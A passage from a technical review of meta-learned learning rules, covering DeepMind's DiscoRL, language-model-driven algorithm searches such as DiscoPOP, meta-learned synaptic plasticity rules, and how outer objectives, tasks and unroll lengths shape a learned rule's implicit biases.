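Disco57 is the rule that Oh and colleagues meta-trained on 57 Atari games. New agents trained with it reached a normalized score of 13.86 on those games, where 0 is random play and 1 is a human reference score. This score averages only the middle half of the results, to limit the effect of a few extreme games. It was higher than the score of any earlier rule, including MuZero, a strong hand-designed system that plans ahead.

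Disco57 was meta-trained on the same 57 games, so its results on other games are better evidence of meta-generalization. It outperformed published methods on ProcGen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels. On NetHack, a complex dungeon game, its score would have placed third in a 2021 competition, although it did not use the game-specific knowledge that the top entries used.

For Disco103, the team added ProcGen and 30 three-dimensional tasks to the meta-training set, bringing it to 103 environments. The new rule did about as well as its predecessor on Atari and better on the other benchmarks. Its agents reached human-level performance on Crafter, a survival game, and came close to MuZero on the puzzle game Sokoban, though neither game was in the meta-training set.

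The team also ran the discovery process on 57 grid worlds similar to LPG's. The resulting rule performed much worse on Atari than Disco57 did. The meta-network had the same design in both cases, so much of Disco57's ability must have come from the environments used for discovery, and any biases it has could have come from them too.

### What the discovered predictions track

Oh and colleagues examined what the predictions y and z represent in Disco57. The predictions often spiked shortly before an important event, such as a reward or a change in how random the policy was. They were also sensitive to different parts of the screen than the policy and value estimates were, particularly to objects that might matter later.

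To check this, the team trained separate networks to predict future events from each output. The discovered predictions contained more information about upcoming large rewards and the future randomness of the policy than the policy or the values did. They therefore aren't just another encoding of value, as LPG's predictions largely seem to be.

The meta-network also bootstraps. When the researchers altered a prediction at a later step, the targets for earlier predictions changed. Setting y and z to zero when calculating ŷ and ẑ, which prevents bootstrapping, lowered performance substantially. Setting them to zero when calculating every target, including the policy's, lowered it further, so the policy targets depend on the discovered predictions.

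### Which policies the rule favors

These experiments don't show which policy DiscoRL favors when several earn the same return. Suppose actions A and B each earn a reward of 1 and action C earns nothing, so every policy that avoids C is optimal. A rule that follows the exact policy gradient, starting from equal probabilities, keeps A and B equally likely by symmetry. An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimated value ends up choosing whichever of the two it slightly overestimates. DiscoRL's meta-network could produce a target with any split between A and B, and an outer objective that measures only return would be the same for every split.

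In a larger environment, the tie might be between a safe route and a risky one with the same average reward. The ablations show that the predictions affect the policy, but not whether they push it toward one of these routes. For example, even if we know that a prediction carries information about future randomness, we don't know whether the rule uses it to make the policy more or less random.

### Tests of Disco103 in 2026

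Oh and colleagues released Disco103's parameters, so others have been able to test it. Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, studied the memory that Disco103 carries between updates. Luo tested the rule on the simple game Catch with every reward multiplied by the same positive number, which doesn't change the best policy. Disco103 performed well with multipliers from 0.001 to 1,000, but only from 1 to 1,000 when Luo reset the memory to zero after every update.

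Luo also transplanted memories between agents. Agents whose rewards were multiplied by 0.001 received a memory from training with large rewards. They scored 0.53 out of a possible 1 if the memory could then change, and 0.02 if Luo kept restoring the transplanted version. With memories from agents whose rewards were equally small, they scored about 0.9 in both cases. Disco103's parameters were the same in all these runs, so measuring its biases in newly initialized agents may not show how it would behave after a different history.

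Another of Luo's experiments reversed the effects of the actions in Catch. Disco103 seemed to recover much better than DQN, a classic hand-designed rule, but DQN recovered better when both kept the same amount of past experience for training.

In small-scale tests in Gaspard's *GREMLIN* (2026), Disco103 scored higher than DQN on two of six human-designed tasks and lower on the other four. These tests don't contradict the *Nature* results, because the agents were small networks that received short lists of numbers instead of images and trained for only 4 million steps.

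Gaspard's main experiment applied DiscoRL's discovery procedure to 16 games whose dynamics and rewards came from random neural networks. The resulting rule beat its untrained starting point on all 26 games tested, including the six human-designed ones. But it was worse than DQN on most games, and worse than Disco103 on five of the six human-designed games. It had far less meta-training than Disco103, so it's unclear whether random games are poor training material or the rule needed more of them.

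The most direct evidence about policies comes from Luo and Li (2026), *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*. They used either Disco103 or MAPPO, a hand-designed rule for teams, to train pairs of agents to prepare soup together in Overcooked, a game set in a cramped kitchen. Agents trained with MAPPO scored 18.49 with their training partners but only 2.99 with unfamiliar ones. Agents trained with Disco103 scored 9.96 with unfamiliar partners, and collided with or blocked them at a lower rate (12.8% compared with 28.1%).

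Luo and Li conclude that MAPPO's pairs had settled into rigid conventions that new partners didn't share. Scores with the original partner can't reveal this kind of difference. However, the two systems also differed in network width and in how they reused past experience. Luo and Li ran controls for such differences, but the result is still weaker evidence about the update rule than a comparison that changed only that rule.

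### Comparing ways to find a rule

Goldie and colleagues compared five ways of producing learned rules in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* Four of them work on neural-network rules or copies of them, and the fifth uses a language model:

| Method | New experience needed | Readability | Handles many inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a neural network as the rule | A lot | Poor | Best |
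| Copy that network into one of the same size | None | Poor | Well |
| Copy it into a smaller network | None | Poor | Well |
| Fit a formula to its outputs | None | Medium | Badly |
| Ask a language model to propose code | Little | Good | Moderately |

They applied these methods to several kinds of rule, including LPO and OPEN. LPO replaces the part of PPO, a widely used hand-designed rule, that discourages large changes to the policy. Researchers had earlier turned LPO by hand into a formula called Discovered Policy Optimisation. OPEN keeps PPO's loss and replaces the optimizer.

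For LPO, the language model's proposals did worst in the meta-training environments and best in new ones, probably because they stayed close to PPO, where the search began. For a version of OPEN, which has many inputs, both the language model's proposals and the fitted formulas failed badly. Copying a neural rule into another network of the same size sometimes improved its results in new environments. Fitting a formula to the rule was unlikely to improve them, contrary to what Chen and colleagues suggested when they introduced Lion.

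The study meta-trained each rule only once, and the language model's rules benefited from settings tuned separately for each test environment. The results still suggest a trade-off for anyone concerned with implicit bias. The readable rules worked best when they had few inputs and resembled a known rule, but the rules that could use many inputs were almost impossible to interpret.

### Readable changes to standard rules

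Later searches used language models to edit larger parts of an algorithm. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) searches over entire update rules. In *RLDiscover*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) used a language model to revise five components of three standard rules (SAC, PPO and DQN), first separately and then together. The evolved programs improved the average return in all 26 combinations of task and rule, with median gains of 40% for SAC, 84% for PPO and 32% for DQN.

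Much of this improvement may come from weak starting points. When the search began from stronger public versions of SAC, the median gain was 2.6%. For almost every task, the reported scores came from the same three runs used to pick the winner from five finalists, which tends to inflate the winner's scores.

Separate searches often found the same changes. Sixteen of the 17 best programs for SAC and all five for PPO trained their value estimates with a robust loss, which gives large errors less weight than squared error does. Using a robust loss can change which policies an agent prefers. Suppose a risky action returns 100 one time in ten and otherwise nothing, while a safe action always returns 5. With squared error, the estimate for the risky action approaches its average return, 10, and the agent prefers it, whereas with absolute error, a simple robust loss, the estimate approaches the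 median, 0, and the agent prefers the safe action. Li and colleagues did not test their programs for this effect, but the programs are readable, so researchers can see which parts to test.

### DiscoPOP, a discovered loss for language models

In *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to search for losses that train language models on human preferences. Each training example is a prompt with two responses, one of which a person preferred. Let ρ be the increase in the log-probability of the preferred response since the start of training, minus the increase for the rejected one. The standard hand-designed method, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses the loss log(1 + e^(−βρ)), where β is a positive hyperparameter. This loss always falls as ρ rises, so training on a pair pushes the model toward the preferred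 response.

GPT-4 proposed losses as code, and the researchers trained a model with each one. They scored the models on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers to 80 questions, and gave GPT-4 the scores before it made its next proposal. After about 100 candidates, they selected DiscoPOP:

loss = (1 − s)·log(1 + e^(−βρ)) + s·e^(−βρ), where s = 1 / (1 + e^(−βρ/0.05))

The weight s shifts the loss from DPO's formula to an exponential one as ρ rises. The exponential is always larger, so the loss goes up during the shift. With β = 0.05, the value used in the search, the formulas give:

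| ρ | DPO loss | DiscoPOP loss |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.974 | 0.974 |
| −2.37 | 0.754 | 0.786 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.847 |
| 1.44 | 0.658 | 0.878 |
| 10 | 0.474 | 0.607 |

DiscoPOP's loss isn't convex: it has a local minimum at ρ = −2.37 and a local maximum at ρ = 1.44. Every pair starts between them, at ρ = 0, so gradient descent on one pair alone would begin by making the model favor the rejected response. In practice, all the pairs share the same weights, so updates for some pairs can carry others past the maximum. When a model was trained to write positive film reviews, 92% of the pairs were past the maximum and 1.35% were between the two points. Responses within the pairs in that 1.35% were unusually similar in quality, and Lu and colleagues suggest that the local minimum may trap pairs with unreliable labels.

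On AlpacaEval, another benchmark judged by GPT-4, DiscoPOP's answers beat GPT-4's 13.2% of the time, compared with 11.2% for DPO's. DiscoPOP was no better than DPO at summarizing forum posts. The candidate with the highest MT-Bench score did slightly worse than DPO on AlpacaEval, so small differences in the search score predicted performance elsewhere poorly.

On the film-review task with β = 0.01, the model trained with DiscoPOP wrote mostly negative reviews, the opposite of what the preference data rewarded. Lu and colleagues suspect that training got stuck in the local minimum. With β at 2.5 or above, the loss spiked and training collapsed. The search tested candidates only at β = 0.05, so neither problem could have affected their scores.

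## Meta-learned plasticity rules

DiscoRL and DiscoPOP change the targets or the loss, but their networks still learn from gradients calculated through the whole network. Nobody knows how a brain could calculate these. Brains seem to learn by changing synapses, the connections between neurons, and each synapse has access only to nearby signals. A plasticity rule works under the same restriction. Researchers search for such rules mainly to learn how brains might work, so they have paid close attention to whether different searches return the same rule, and have often found that they don't.

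### A general formula for plasticity

Let x be the activity of the neuron that sends a signal (the presynaptic neuron), y the activity of the neuron that receives it (the postsynaptic neuron), and w the weight of the connection between them. Mehta, Tyulmankov and colleagues (2024), in *Model-based inference of synaptic plasticity rules*, write the change in the weight as a polynomial:

Δw = sum over a, b and c of θ_abc · xᵃ · yᵇ · wᶜ, where each exponent is 0, 1 or 2

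The outer loop sets the 27 coefficients, which all the connections share. If θ₁₁₀ is 1 and the rest are zero, the formula gives Hebb's rule, Δw = xy, which strengthens a connection when its two neurons are active together. Setting θ₀₂₁ to −1 as well gives Oja's rule, Δw = xy − y²w.

Suppose the two-weight model receives the input (2, 1) repeatedly, and its output y starts out positive. Under Hebb's rule, every step adds a multiple of (2, 1) to the weights. This raises the output, which makes the next step larger, so the weights grow without limit. Under Oja's rule with small steps, the subtracted term eventually balances the growth. The weights settle at about (0.89, 0.45), a vector of length 1 in the direction of (2, 1), and the output settles at about 2.24.

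Neither rule uses the target output of 5, so the inner loop need not use the gradient of a task loss. The task can influence learning only through the outer objective, which selects coefficients that make these local changes useful. Such a rule has no training error to reduce, so the relevant bias is which weights it favors among those that perform the task equally well. Many plasticity rules also use a third signal that reaches every synapse, such as a reward, and some use error signals.

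Mehta and colleagues used the formula, extended with a reward term, to infer rules from observations. Their outer objective measured how closely a model's activity or choices matched the data. They recovered Oja's rule from simulated activity, and the method stayed accurate with data from only half the neurons. They also applied it to the choices 18 fruit flies made between two odors, and inferred a rule in which weights gradually decay, so the flies forget what they have learned. They found that an inferred rule can match a network's activity well but its weights badly. This can happen when the true rule only strengthens connections, because the neurons' outputs eventually reach their maximum and further changes to the weights have little effect on activity.

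### Rules evolved for three tasks

In *Evolving interpretable plasticity for spiking networks* (2021), Jordan, Schmidt and colleagues evolved whole formulas instead of tuning coefficients. Their networks used spiking neurons, which communicate through brief pulses. Each evolutionary run needed 1,000 to 10,000 simulations, and they repeated the search from different starting points on three tasks.

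In the first task, a "student" neuron had to match the electrical potential of a "teacher" neuron. About half the runs found good rules, and two of them found exactly

Δw = η·(v − u)·s

where v is the teacher's potential, u is the student's, s is the recent input through the connection and η is the step size. This is a form of gradient descent. Like the *AutoML-Zero* search that found backpropagation, the search arrived at a known gradient method when the task supplied a target. Another run found the same formula multiplied by (2u − 1)/v. When the two potentials are large and nearly equal, this factor is close to 2, so the rule is gradient descent with a doubled step size. If v is 20 and u is only 10, the factor is 0.95.

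In the second task, the only feedback was a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The search rediscovered a rule that people had already proposed, which scored 216. One new rule scored 242. It changed the weights after both correct and wrong answers early in training, and later mostly after wrong ones. Another new rule scored 247, about 2% higher, but never changed a weight after a correct answer.

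In the third task, a neuron had to detect a recurring pattern of input spikes among random ones, without feedback. Jordan and colleagues analyzed in detail two rules that do this reliably. Let E be a number between 0 and 1 that is larger the closer together two spikes are. If the weight is 0.5 and the postsynaptic neuron fires just before the presynaptic one, the first rule's timing term strengthens the connection by 0.5E, while the second rule's weakens it by 2E. Both rules also contain terms that don't depend on timing.

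Jordan and colleagues warn that a search can exploit unintended features of a task. In the third task, they had to make the neurons involved in the pattern fire as often on average as the others. Otherwise, a rule could have scored well by detecting the difference in firing rates instead of the pattern.

### Rules that build and maintain a sequence

The zebra finch times its song with a brain region whose neurons fire one after another. In *Discovering plasticity rules that organize and maintain neural circuits*, Bell, Duffy and Fairhall (2024) searched for rules that could make a randomly connected network fire in such a sequence. The network had 25 excitatory neurons, which make other neurons more likely to fire, and 8 inhibitory neurons, which make them less likely to.

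The outer objective measured how accurately a simple decoder could read the elapsed time from the network's activity. It also penalized high activity and large weight changes. The network received no information about its score. The researchers applied each candidate rule to 10 random networks and activated each network 400 times.

They repeated the search and examined 14 of the resulting rules. Removing one term at a time revealed that three terms did most of the work:

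Δw = c₀·x̃·y − c₁·x·ỹ − c₂·w·ỹ·y

Here x̃ and ỹ are averages of each neuron's recent activity. The first term strengthens a connection if the presynaptic neuron fired before the postsynaptic one, and the second weakens it if they fired in the opposite order. The third limits growth much as the subtracted term in Oja's rule does.

Bell and colleagues then repeated the search while randomly removing synapses and adding weak new ones in half of the networks. The main terms were now

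Δw = c₀ + c₁·x̃·y − c₂·ỹ·y − c₃·w·ỹ·y

The constant c₀ lets weak new synapses grow, and the c₂ term keeps the synapses from all growing. The search dropped the term that penalized the wrong firing order. Bell and colleagues suggest that this term and the new c₂ term have partly the same effect, since both can suppress connections that run against the sequence. The search kept one or the other depending on whether the networks lost synapses.

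The researchers also compared the learned rules with an older, hand-designed rule with fixed limits on the weights. The learned rules kept time better when each synapse had a 10% chance of disappearing during the test. In undisturbed networks, the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

### Learning with random feedback

Backpropagation sends errors backward through connections whose weights mirror the forward ones. Brains are not known to have such matching connections. Feedback alignment instead sends errors back through fixed random weights, but it learns slowly in deep networks. Shervani-Tabar and Rosenbaum (2023), in *Meta-learning biologically plausible plasticity rules with random feedback pathways*, searched for a rule that would make learning with random feedback faster.

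Error signals enter this inner loop, but each weight's update uses only the activities and errors of the two neurons it connects and, in some terms, the weight itself. For Oja's rule, the update has the single-connection form above. Each run trained a five-layer network from new random weights on 250 images of handwritten characters from five classes, one image at a time. With tuned step sizes, backpropagation reached about 70% accuracy and feedback alignment about 25%, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing.

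The search could combine ten terms, and the outer objective included a penalty on the size of the coefficients. All but three of the coefficients shrank toward zero, and accuracy came close to that of backpropagation. The remaining terms were:

- the postsynaptic error times the presynaptic activity, which is the ordinary feedback-alignment update;
- the postsynaptic error times the presynaptic error;
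- Oja's rule.

The error-times-error term pushes the forward weights toward a mirror image of the random feedback weights, so the errors reaching the earlier layers become more like those of backpropagation. In a three-layer network, adding this term to every layer's update reduced the angle between these errors and backpropagation's from 77° to 50° in one hidden layer and from 82° to 28° in the other.

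Oja's rule also raised accuracy substantially when Shervani-Tabar and Rosenbaum added it to feedback alignment alone, but it barely changed these angles. It made the weights of different neurons in a layer less correlated, which helped the layer extract distinct features from the images. This effect depends on the layer's activity, not the labels, so Oja's rule can favor certain weights regardless of which answers are correct. The researchers left pure Hebbian learning out of the ten terms because it made activity grow out of control.

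### Degeneracy: different rules with the same score

Many different plasticity rules can achieve the same result, which neuroscientists call degeneracy. The six-parameter formula in Confavreux and colleagues' 2025 study helps explain how this happens. A presynaptic spike changes the weight by α + κ·ȳ, and a postsynaptic spike changes it by β + γ·x̄. The traces x̄ and ȳ record each neuron's recent spikes and decay with time constants τ_pre and τ_post. In one task, the outer objective was for networks of 10,000 neurons to fire at an average of 10 spikes per second.

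Consider only the connections between excitatory neurons, and suppose these neurons fire independently at an average rate r. The traces then average r·τ_pre and r·τ_post, so the weights stop changing on average when

α + β + (γ·τ_pre + κ·τ_post)·r = 0

A target rate therefore fixes only one combination of the six numbers. If γ and κ are both −1 and both times are 0.02 seconds, any α and β that add up to 0.4 give 10 spikes per second. With α = 0.4 and β = 0, a postsynaptic spike with no recent presynaptic spike leaves the weight unchanged, but with α = 1 and β = −0.6, the same spike weakens the connection. In the searches, candidate rules with a higher α tended to have a lower β, which reflects this trade-off.

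Another task was to make a network respond more strongly to a familiar stimulus than to a new one. Two searches from the same starting point found rules that change synapses differently after the same pairs of spikes.

Confavreux and colleagues also tried more flexible formulas, which met the outer objective but often produced strange behavior that the objective did not measure. Using a formula with 21 adjustable numbers for each type of connection, the search found rules that let the network distinguish familiar from new stimuli, but most neurons were either silent or fired in regular patterns at unrealistic rates. Most connections between excitatory neurons fell to zero, while those from inhibitory to excitatory neurons jumped between zero and the maximum within milliseconds. On the firing-rate task, rules from this formula and from a small neural network were also less stable than the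 six-number rules when the simulation ran longer than in meta-training.

To rule out such behavior, the researchers had to penalize it and restart the search. In *Meta-learning families of plasticity rules in recurrent spiking networks using simulation-based inference* (2023), Confavreux, Ramesh and colleagues had avoided such restarts by filtering a large set of rules through one criterion after another. They applied 15 measures of activity and weights to networks of 5,120 neurons, and simulated about 200,000 rules for each of two types of formula. With the polynomial formula, none of the first 10,000 random rules met all the criteria, but more than half of those in the final round did. Thousands of different combinations of rules passed.

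Some networks passed one test for irregular firing only because a few of their neurons fired at unrealistically high rates, so the team used several measures for each property. The criteria were fairly loose, allowing, for example, average firing rates from 1 to 50 spikes per second, so the rules that passed were all acceptable but not exactly equal. In *Memory by a thousand rules*, Confavreux, Harrington and colleagues (2025) later obtained thousands of sets of four cooperating rules, one for each type of connection, selected only for keeping the networks stable.

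A larger search gave similar results with a more realistic model. In *Discovering Heterogeneous Synaptic Plasticity Rules via Large-Scale Neural Evolution*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2026) evolved a population of 4,000 rules over 150 generations in a 3,000-neuron model of the mouse visual cortex. The model had 289 possible types of connection, each with its own coefficients, so every rule had more than 2,600 adjustable numbers. The search scored the rules on how well the model detected when an image changed, how simple the rules were, and how realistic the neurons' activity was.

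Of the 70 rules in the final selection, 34 changed a weight whenever the presynaptic neuron fired, by an amount that depended only on the type of connection. The best of these scored 70.3 on the task, compared with 71.9 for a rule with five terms, one of which used reward. Simple formulas were probably common in the selection because the search rewarded simplicity.

As in the two-weight example, the outer objective therefore doesn't determine the rule, or the aspects of its behavior that were never scored. But counting the different formulas is a poor way to measure how much the rules differ in practice. Jordan and colleagues' student–teacher formulas look different but behave almost identically near the target, while their two pattern-detection rules can push the same weight in opposite directions. Conversely, the 34 rules that share a formula in Ye and colleagues' selection can have different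 coefficients for each of the 289 connection types. Different rules may also produce similar trained networks.

### When a simple formula can't replace the learned rule

Even if many rules can do the same job, a complicated one may be hard to replace with a simple formula. Cheng, Lansdell and colleagues (2021) tried to do so in *Augmenting Supervised Learning by Meta-learning Unsupervised Local Rules*, but failed. They trained networks to classify the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST, updating the weights twice for each example. First, a small neural network, which served as the plasticity rule, computed a local update from x, y and w. Then backpropagation adjusted both the classifier and the small network. The classifiers reached higher accuracy than with backpropagation alone.

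Cheng and colleagues trained 100 such pairs and averaged the 100 rules after training. The average rule was almost exactly linear:

Δw ≈ 2y

It hardly depended on the presynaptic activity or the current weight. But when the researchers used this formula in place of the learned rule, accuracy fell below that of ordinary backpropagation. They offer three possible explanations.

The rule kept changing while the classifier learned, but the researchers examined it only at the end. It may have been useful early on and later only preserved weights that were already good. In that case, the formula describes the rule at a stage when there was little left to learn.

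Another possible explanation is that averaging hid how the individual rules behave. For instance, the rules Δw = 2y + 10xy and Δw = 2y − 10xy average to 2y, which is not close to either. Degeneracy makes this more plausible, because the average of several good but different rules need not be a good rule.

Finally, the best rule may be different at every moment of training, so no fixed formula could match it. The experiments don't distinguish between these possibilities. Testing individual rules saved at different stages of training would help, and Cheng and colleagues suggest studying how the rule changes over time.

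The linear formula may also have left out a small but important part of the rule. It explained almost all the variation in the size of the updates, but not necessarily almost all of their effect on accuracy. A close fit to a rule's outputs is therefore weak evidence that a formula will train networks in the same way or have the same implicit bias.

### The scale of the evidence

Researchers have so far shown meta-learned plasticity rules working only in fairly small networks or on simple tasks. Bell and colleagues' networks had 33 neurons. Shervani-Tabar and Rosenbaum's had about 180,000 weights, while the largest language model trained with Celo2 has several thousand times as many. The spiking networks with thousands of neurons only had to keep their activity stable, recognize a familiar stimulus or detect a change in an image.

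Recent work still uses small tasks. *AutoHebb* (Levine, van Dijk and Kay, 2026) trained networks to learn the order of eight items, each represented by a list of 100 numbers. Each network saw only neighboring pairs, such as A and B or B and C, and learned which item ranked higher. With its weights frozen, it then had to rank pairs it had never seen, such as B and E. The inner loop used a Hebbian rule in which a second small network controlled the size and sign of each update, based on the main network's activity and whether its answer was correct.

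Levine and colleagues' networks did better than other learning models on such tasks. The training pairs don't guarantee that a network will rank the other pairs correctly, so success requires a bias toward consistent rankings. The outer loop set both the network's fixed weights and its plasticity rule, so this bias could come from either. Shervani-Tabar and Rosenbaum avoided a similar ambiguity by starting every run from new random weights.

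Larger searches are difficult because each candidate rule needs many simulations, and the number of candidates rises quickly as the formula becomes more flexible. It is therefore unknown whether degeneracy would be as common on harder tasks. A more demanding outer objective would rule out some alternative rules, but larger networks and more flexible rules would add new ones.

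## How preferences get into a learned rule

The searches for plasticity rules often found several rules with equally good scores, so the score alone can't explain all of a learned rule's preferences. The outer objective rewards some preferences, while others come from the meta-training tasks, the length of the unrolls, the rule's inputs and form, or the search method.

### Average or final loss, training or validation loss

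Suppose two rules train the same network with these results:

| | Training loss at 25% of the run | At 50% | At 75% | At the end | Average of the four | Validation loss at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.13 | 0.9 |
| Rule B | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.40 | 1.1 |

An outer objective based on average training loss would select rule A. One based on final training loss would select rule B, even though rule B's loss rises partway through the run. One based on final validation loss would select rule A, because rule B fits the training data more closely but does worse on new examples.

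VeLO's loss, like rule B's, can rise partway through a run because Metz and colleagues scored VeLO on final training loss, which they believe often matters most to users. A network saved halfway through a long run may be worse than the final network from a run set to half that length.

Validation loss can separate rules that fit the training data equally well, unlike training loss, so the outer loop can use it to select for implicit bias. Metz and colleagues used average validation loss to score their 2020 optimizer, which turned out to pull weights toward zero. That optimizer also received a validation loss as an input during training. To keep this input separate from the score, they split each dataset into four parts: one for computing gradients, one for the validation loss that the rule received, one for scoring the rule, and one for the final test.

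### Meta-training for robustness to noise

Pascanu and colleagues argue that choosing the right optimizer can be an effective way to build desired properties into a network. With a learned rule, researchers can try this by including a measure of the property in the outer objective.

Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019), in *Using learned optimizers to make models robust to input noise*, learned an update rule for a small image classifier on CIFAR-10. The inner loop trained the classifier on clean images only. The outer loop adjusted the rule's parameters to reduce the classifier's loss on validation images with random noise added to every pixel. The noise could therefore affect the rule only through the outer loop.

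The resulting classifiers handled noisy images better than classifiers trained on clean images with Adam at every noise level tested. At the noise level used in meta-training, they also did better than classifiers trained on noisy images with Adam, though the latter did better at higher noise levels.

This comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the noisy outer objective. The learned optimizer received the current weights and the step number as inputs, so it could learn to shrink weights or lower the step size over time, while the version of Adam in the comparison could do neither.

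A second experiment included a better control, a learned optimizer meta-trained on clean validation images. The main optimizer's outer objective now used seven kinds of image corruption, and the researchers tested the results on two of these (shot noise and brightness changes) and on two new kinds (frosted-glass blur and fog). Compared with the control, the optimizer meta-trained on corrupted images did better on shot noise and frosted-glass blur but worse on brightness changes and fog. Training directly on corrupted images helped much more than changing the outer objective.

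The outer objective therefore produced robustness to some of what it measured, but not all. Each optimizer was also specific to one dataset and one network design, so it may have learned facts about CIFAR-10 rather than a general preference for robust solutions.

### Meta-training for flat minima

A minimum of the loss is flat if the loss rises slowly as the weights move away from it. Flat minima often generalize better than sharp ones, though sharp minima can also generalize well. The Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, describes the curvature in each direction, and its spectral norm gives the strongest curvature.

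Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Generalize Provably in Learning to Optimize*, added this curvature to the outer objective:

J(θ) = final training loss + λ · (spectral norm of the Hessian at the final weights)

The rule's inputs contain no information about the penalty, and the inner-loop loss is unchanged. After meta-training, the rule should therefore tend toward flat minima without computing any curvature. A second version of the objective replaced the Hessian term with local entropy, which measures how low the loss is throughout a neighborhood of the final weights.

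Yang and colleagues proved a bound on how much worse a network trained on a new task does than the best possible network for that task. Leaving out terms that vanish with more data and longer training, it has the form

excess loss ≤ ½ · D² · (B + S)

B is the limit on curvature that the penalty achieves in meta-training. D and S measure how much the new task differs from the meta-training task, and D includes the distance between their solutions. If S is zero and D is 0.1, lowering B from 100 to 10 lowers the bound from 0.5 to 0.05. A flatter loss helps because it rises less at a given distance from the best weights.

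The proof assumes that the loss curves upward in every direction around the solution. This fails when a continuous set of weights fits the data exactly, as in the two-weight regression example, because the loss doesn't change along that set. In that example, the curvature is also the same at every exact fit, so the penalty couldn't favor one over another. The bound also compares the weights from the two tasks directly, which requires networks of the same size, but most of the networks in the paper's experiments differed in size from the one used in meta-training.

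In those experiments, Yang and colleagues added the penalties to two existing learned-optimizer designs, meta-trained them on small MNIST networks, and tested them on four other networks. An approximation of the Hessian penalty raised test accuracy on all four. On the largest, accuracy rose from 10%, which is chance level, to over 95%. But the penalty usually lowered the training loss substantially too, so much of the improvement may come from more reliable training rather than from a preference for flat solutions among those that fit equally well.

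### Learned losses and label smoothing

Preferences can enter a learned loss in the same way, even when ordinary gradient descent still makes the updates. *Effective Regularization Through Loss-Function Metalearning* (Gonzalez and Miikkulainen, 2021) analyzes TaylorGLO, which writes the loss as a polynomial with 12 adjustable numbers. An evolutionary algorithm selects the numbers that give the highest validation accuracy after partial training.

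The evolved losses discourage networks from becoming too confident. For example, an earlier search found a loss called Baikal that falls as the output approaches the correct answer but rises steeply just before reaching it. People had already designed a technique with a similar effect, label smoothing, which trains a network toward a probability such as 0.9 for the correct class instead of 1. With two classes, the losses are:

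| Probability given to the correct class | Ordinary loss | Loss with label smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.325 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.470 |

The ordinary loss keeps falling as confidence rises, whereas the smoothed loss is lowest at 0.9. Gonzalez and Miikkulainen proved that if TaylorGLO can represent a loss, it can also represent label-smoothed versions of that loss. The search can therefore find label smoothing even if nobody includes it as an option, though any particular search may not.

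*Meta-Learning Loss Functions for Deep Neural Networks* (Raymond, 2025) provides further evidence from a different search method. Patterns in the losses it found inspired a new form of label smoothing that needs less time and memory. In both cases, the outer objective measured performance, and the search found losses that improved it by lowering confidence. This also affects what theory can predict, because the margin theorems for gradient descent assume a loss that keeps falling as confidence grows.

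Besides affecting confidence, a learned loss can set the step size, because doubling the loss doubles every gradient, as Raymond, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Meta-Learning Neural Procedural Biases*. If the loss changes during training, it can act as a step-size schedule. The step size and batch size together determine the amount of random noise in training, so a learned loss can also imitate the effect of a different batch size. We therefore can't tell which kind of preference the outer loop introduced just from knowing which component it adjusted.

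### Tasks and inputs

The outer loop averages scores over tasks, so it favors preferences that help on the most common or most heavily weighted tasks. *AutoML-Zero* gave direct evidence of this. Its searches added noise inside the network only when training examples were scarce. The same could happen to implicit bias when the score is validation loss. If the correct answer usually depended on only one input, the outer loop would tend to favor rules that leave most weights near zero.

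Meta-training on more tasks makes the learned rule depend less on any one of them. When Metz and colleagues meta-trained their 2020 optimizer on larger samples from about 6,000 tasks, it reached lower losses on new tasks and performed more consistently. But every task had to take less than a tenth of a second per training step, so meta-training never included large models.

The rule's inputs and form determine which preferences it can express. *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Jackson, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of inputs by giving LPG, the reinforcement-learning rule from 2020, the fraction of training completed and the total length of the run as additional inputs. The paper used evolution strategies to meta-train versions with and without these inputs, and scored both on the agent's return at the end of training.

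Only the version that received the new inputs adapted its behavior to the length of the run. In longer runs, it kept the agent's choices random for longer, giving the agent more time to explore. The original version reduced randomness on the same schedule regardless of how much training remained. The version with the new inputs also earned higher final returns at every run length. Adding a hand-designed step-size schedule to the original version made no significant difference.

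### Short unrolls favor small steps

Short unrolls reduce the compute needed for meta-training, but they favor rules that make quick gains. *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2018) studied this effect on a simple loss with 1,000 weights and noisy gradients. The loss was steep in some directions and shallow in others.

With large steps, the noise makes the weights jump back and forth in the steep directions. Reducing the step size shrinks these jumps and lowers the loss immediately, but it also slows progress in the shallow directions. If the curvature in a shallow direction is 0.01, 100 steps of gradient descent remove about 63% of the error there with a step size of 1, but only about 10% with a step size of 0.1.

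Wu and colleagues compared three ways to set the step size and momentum over 250 steps:

| Method | Final loss |
|---|---|
| Choose values that minimize the loss at the end of the run | 4.25 |
| Keep the best fixed values | 42.19 |
| At each step, choose values that minimize the loss after the next step | 63.86 |

The last method shrank the steps far too early. It would have been optimal if the gradients had no noise, or if there was no momentum and the curvature and noise were the same in every direction.

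The researchers found the same problem with a network trained on MNIST. They chose one step-size schedule for its results after 100 steps and another for its results after 20,000. When they ran both for 20,000 steps, the first gave a training loss more than 1,000 times as high as the second. The difference in classification errors was smaller.

These experiments adjusted only step sizes and momentum, but Wu and colleagues warn that a full learned optimizer could contain a similar schedule implicitly. Such a rule would tend to leave the weights near their starting values in shallow directions. This preference would not have been part of the meta-training objective, and it could disappear if the same rule were meta-trained on longer unrolls.

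### The search method has preferences too

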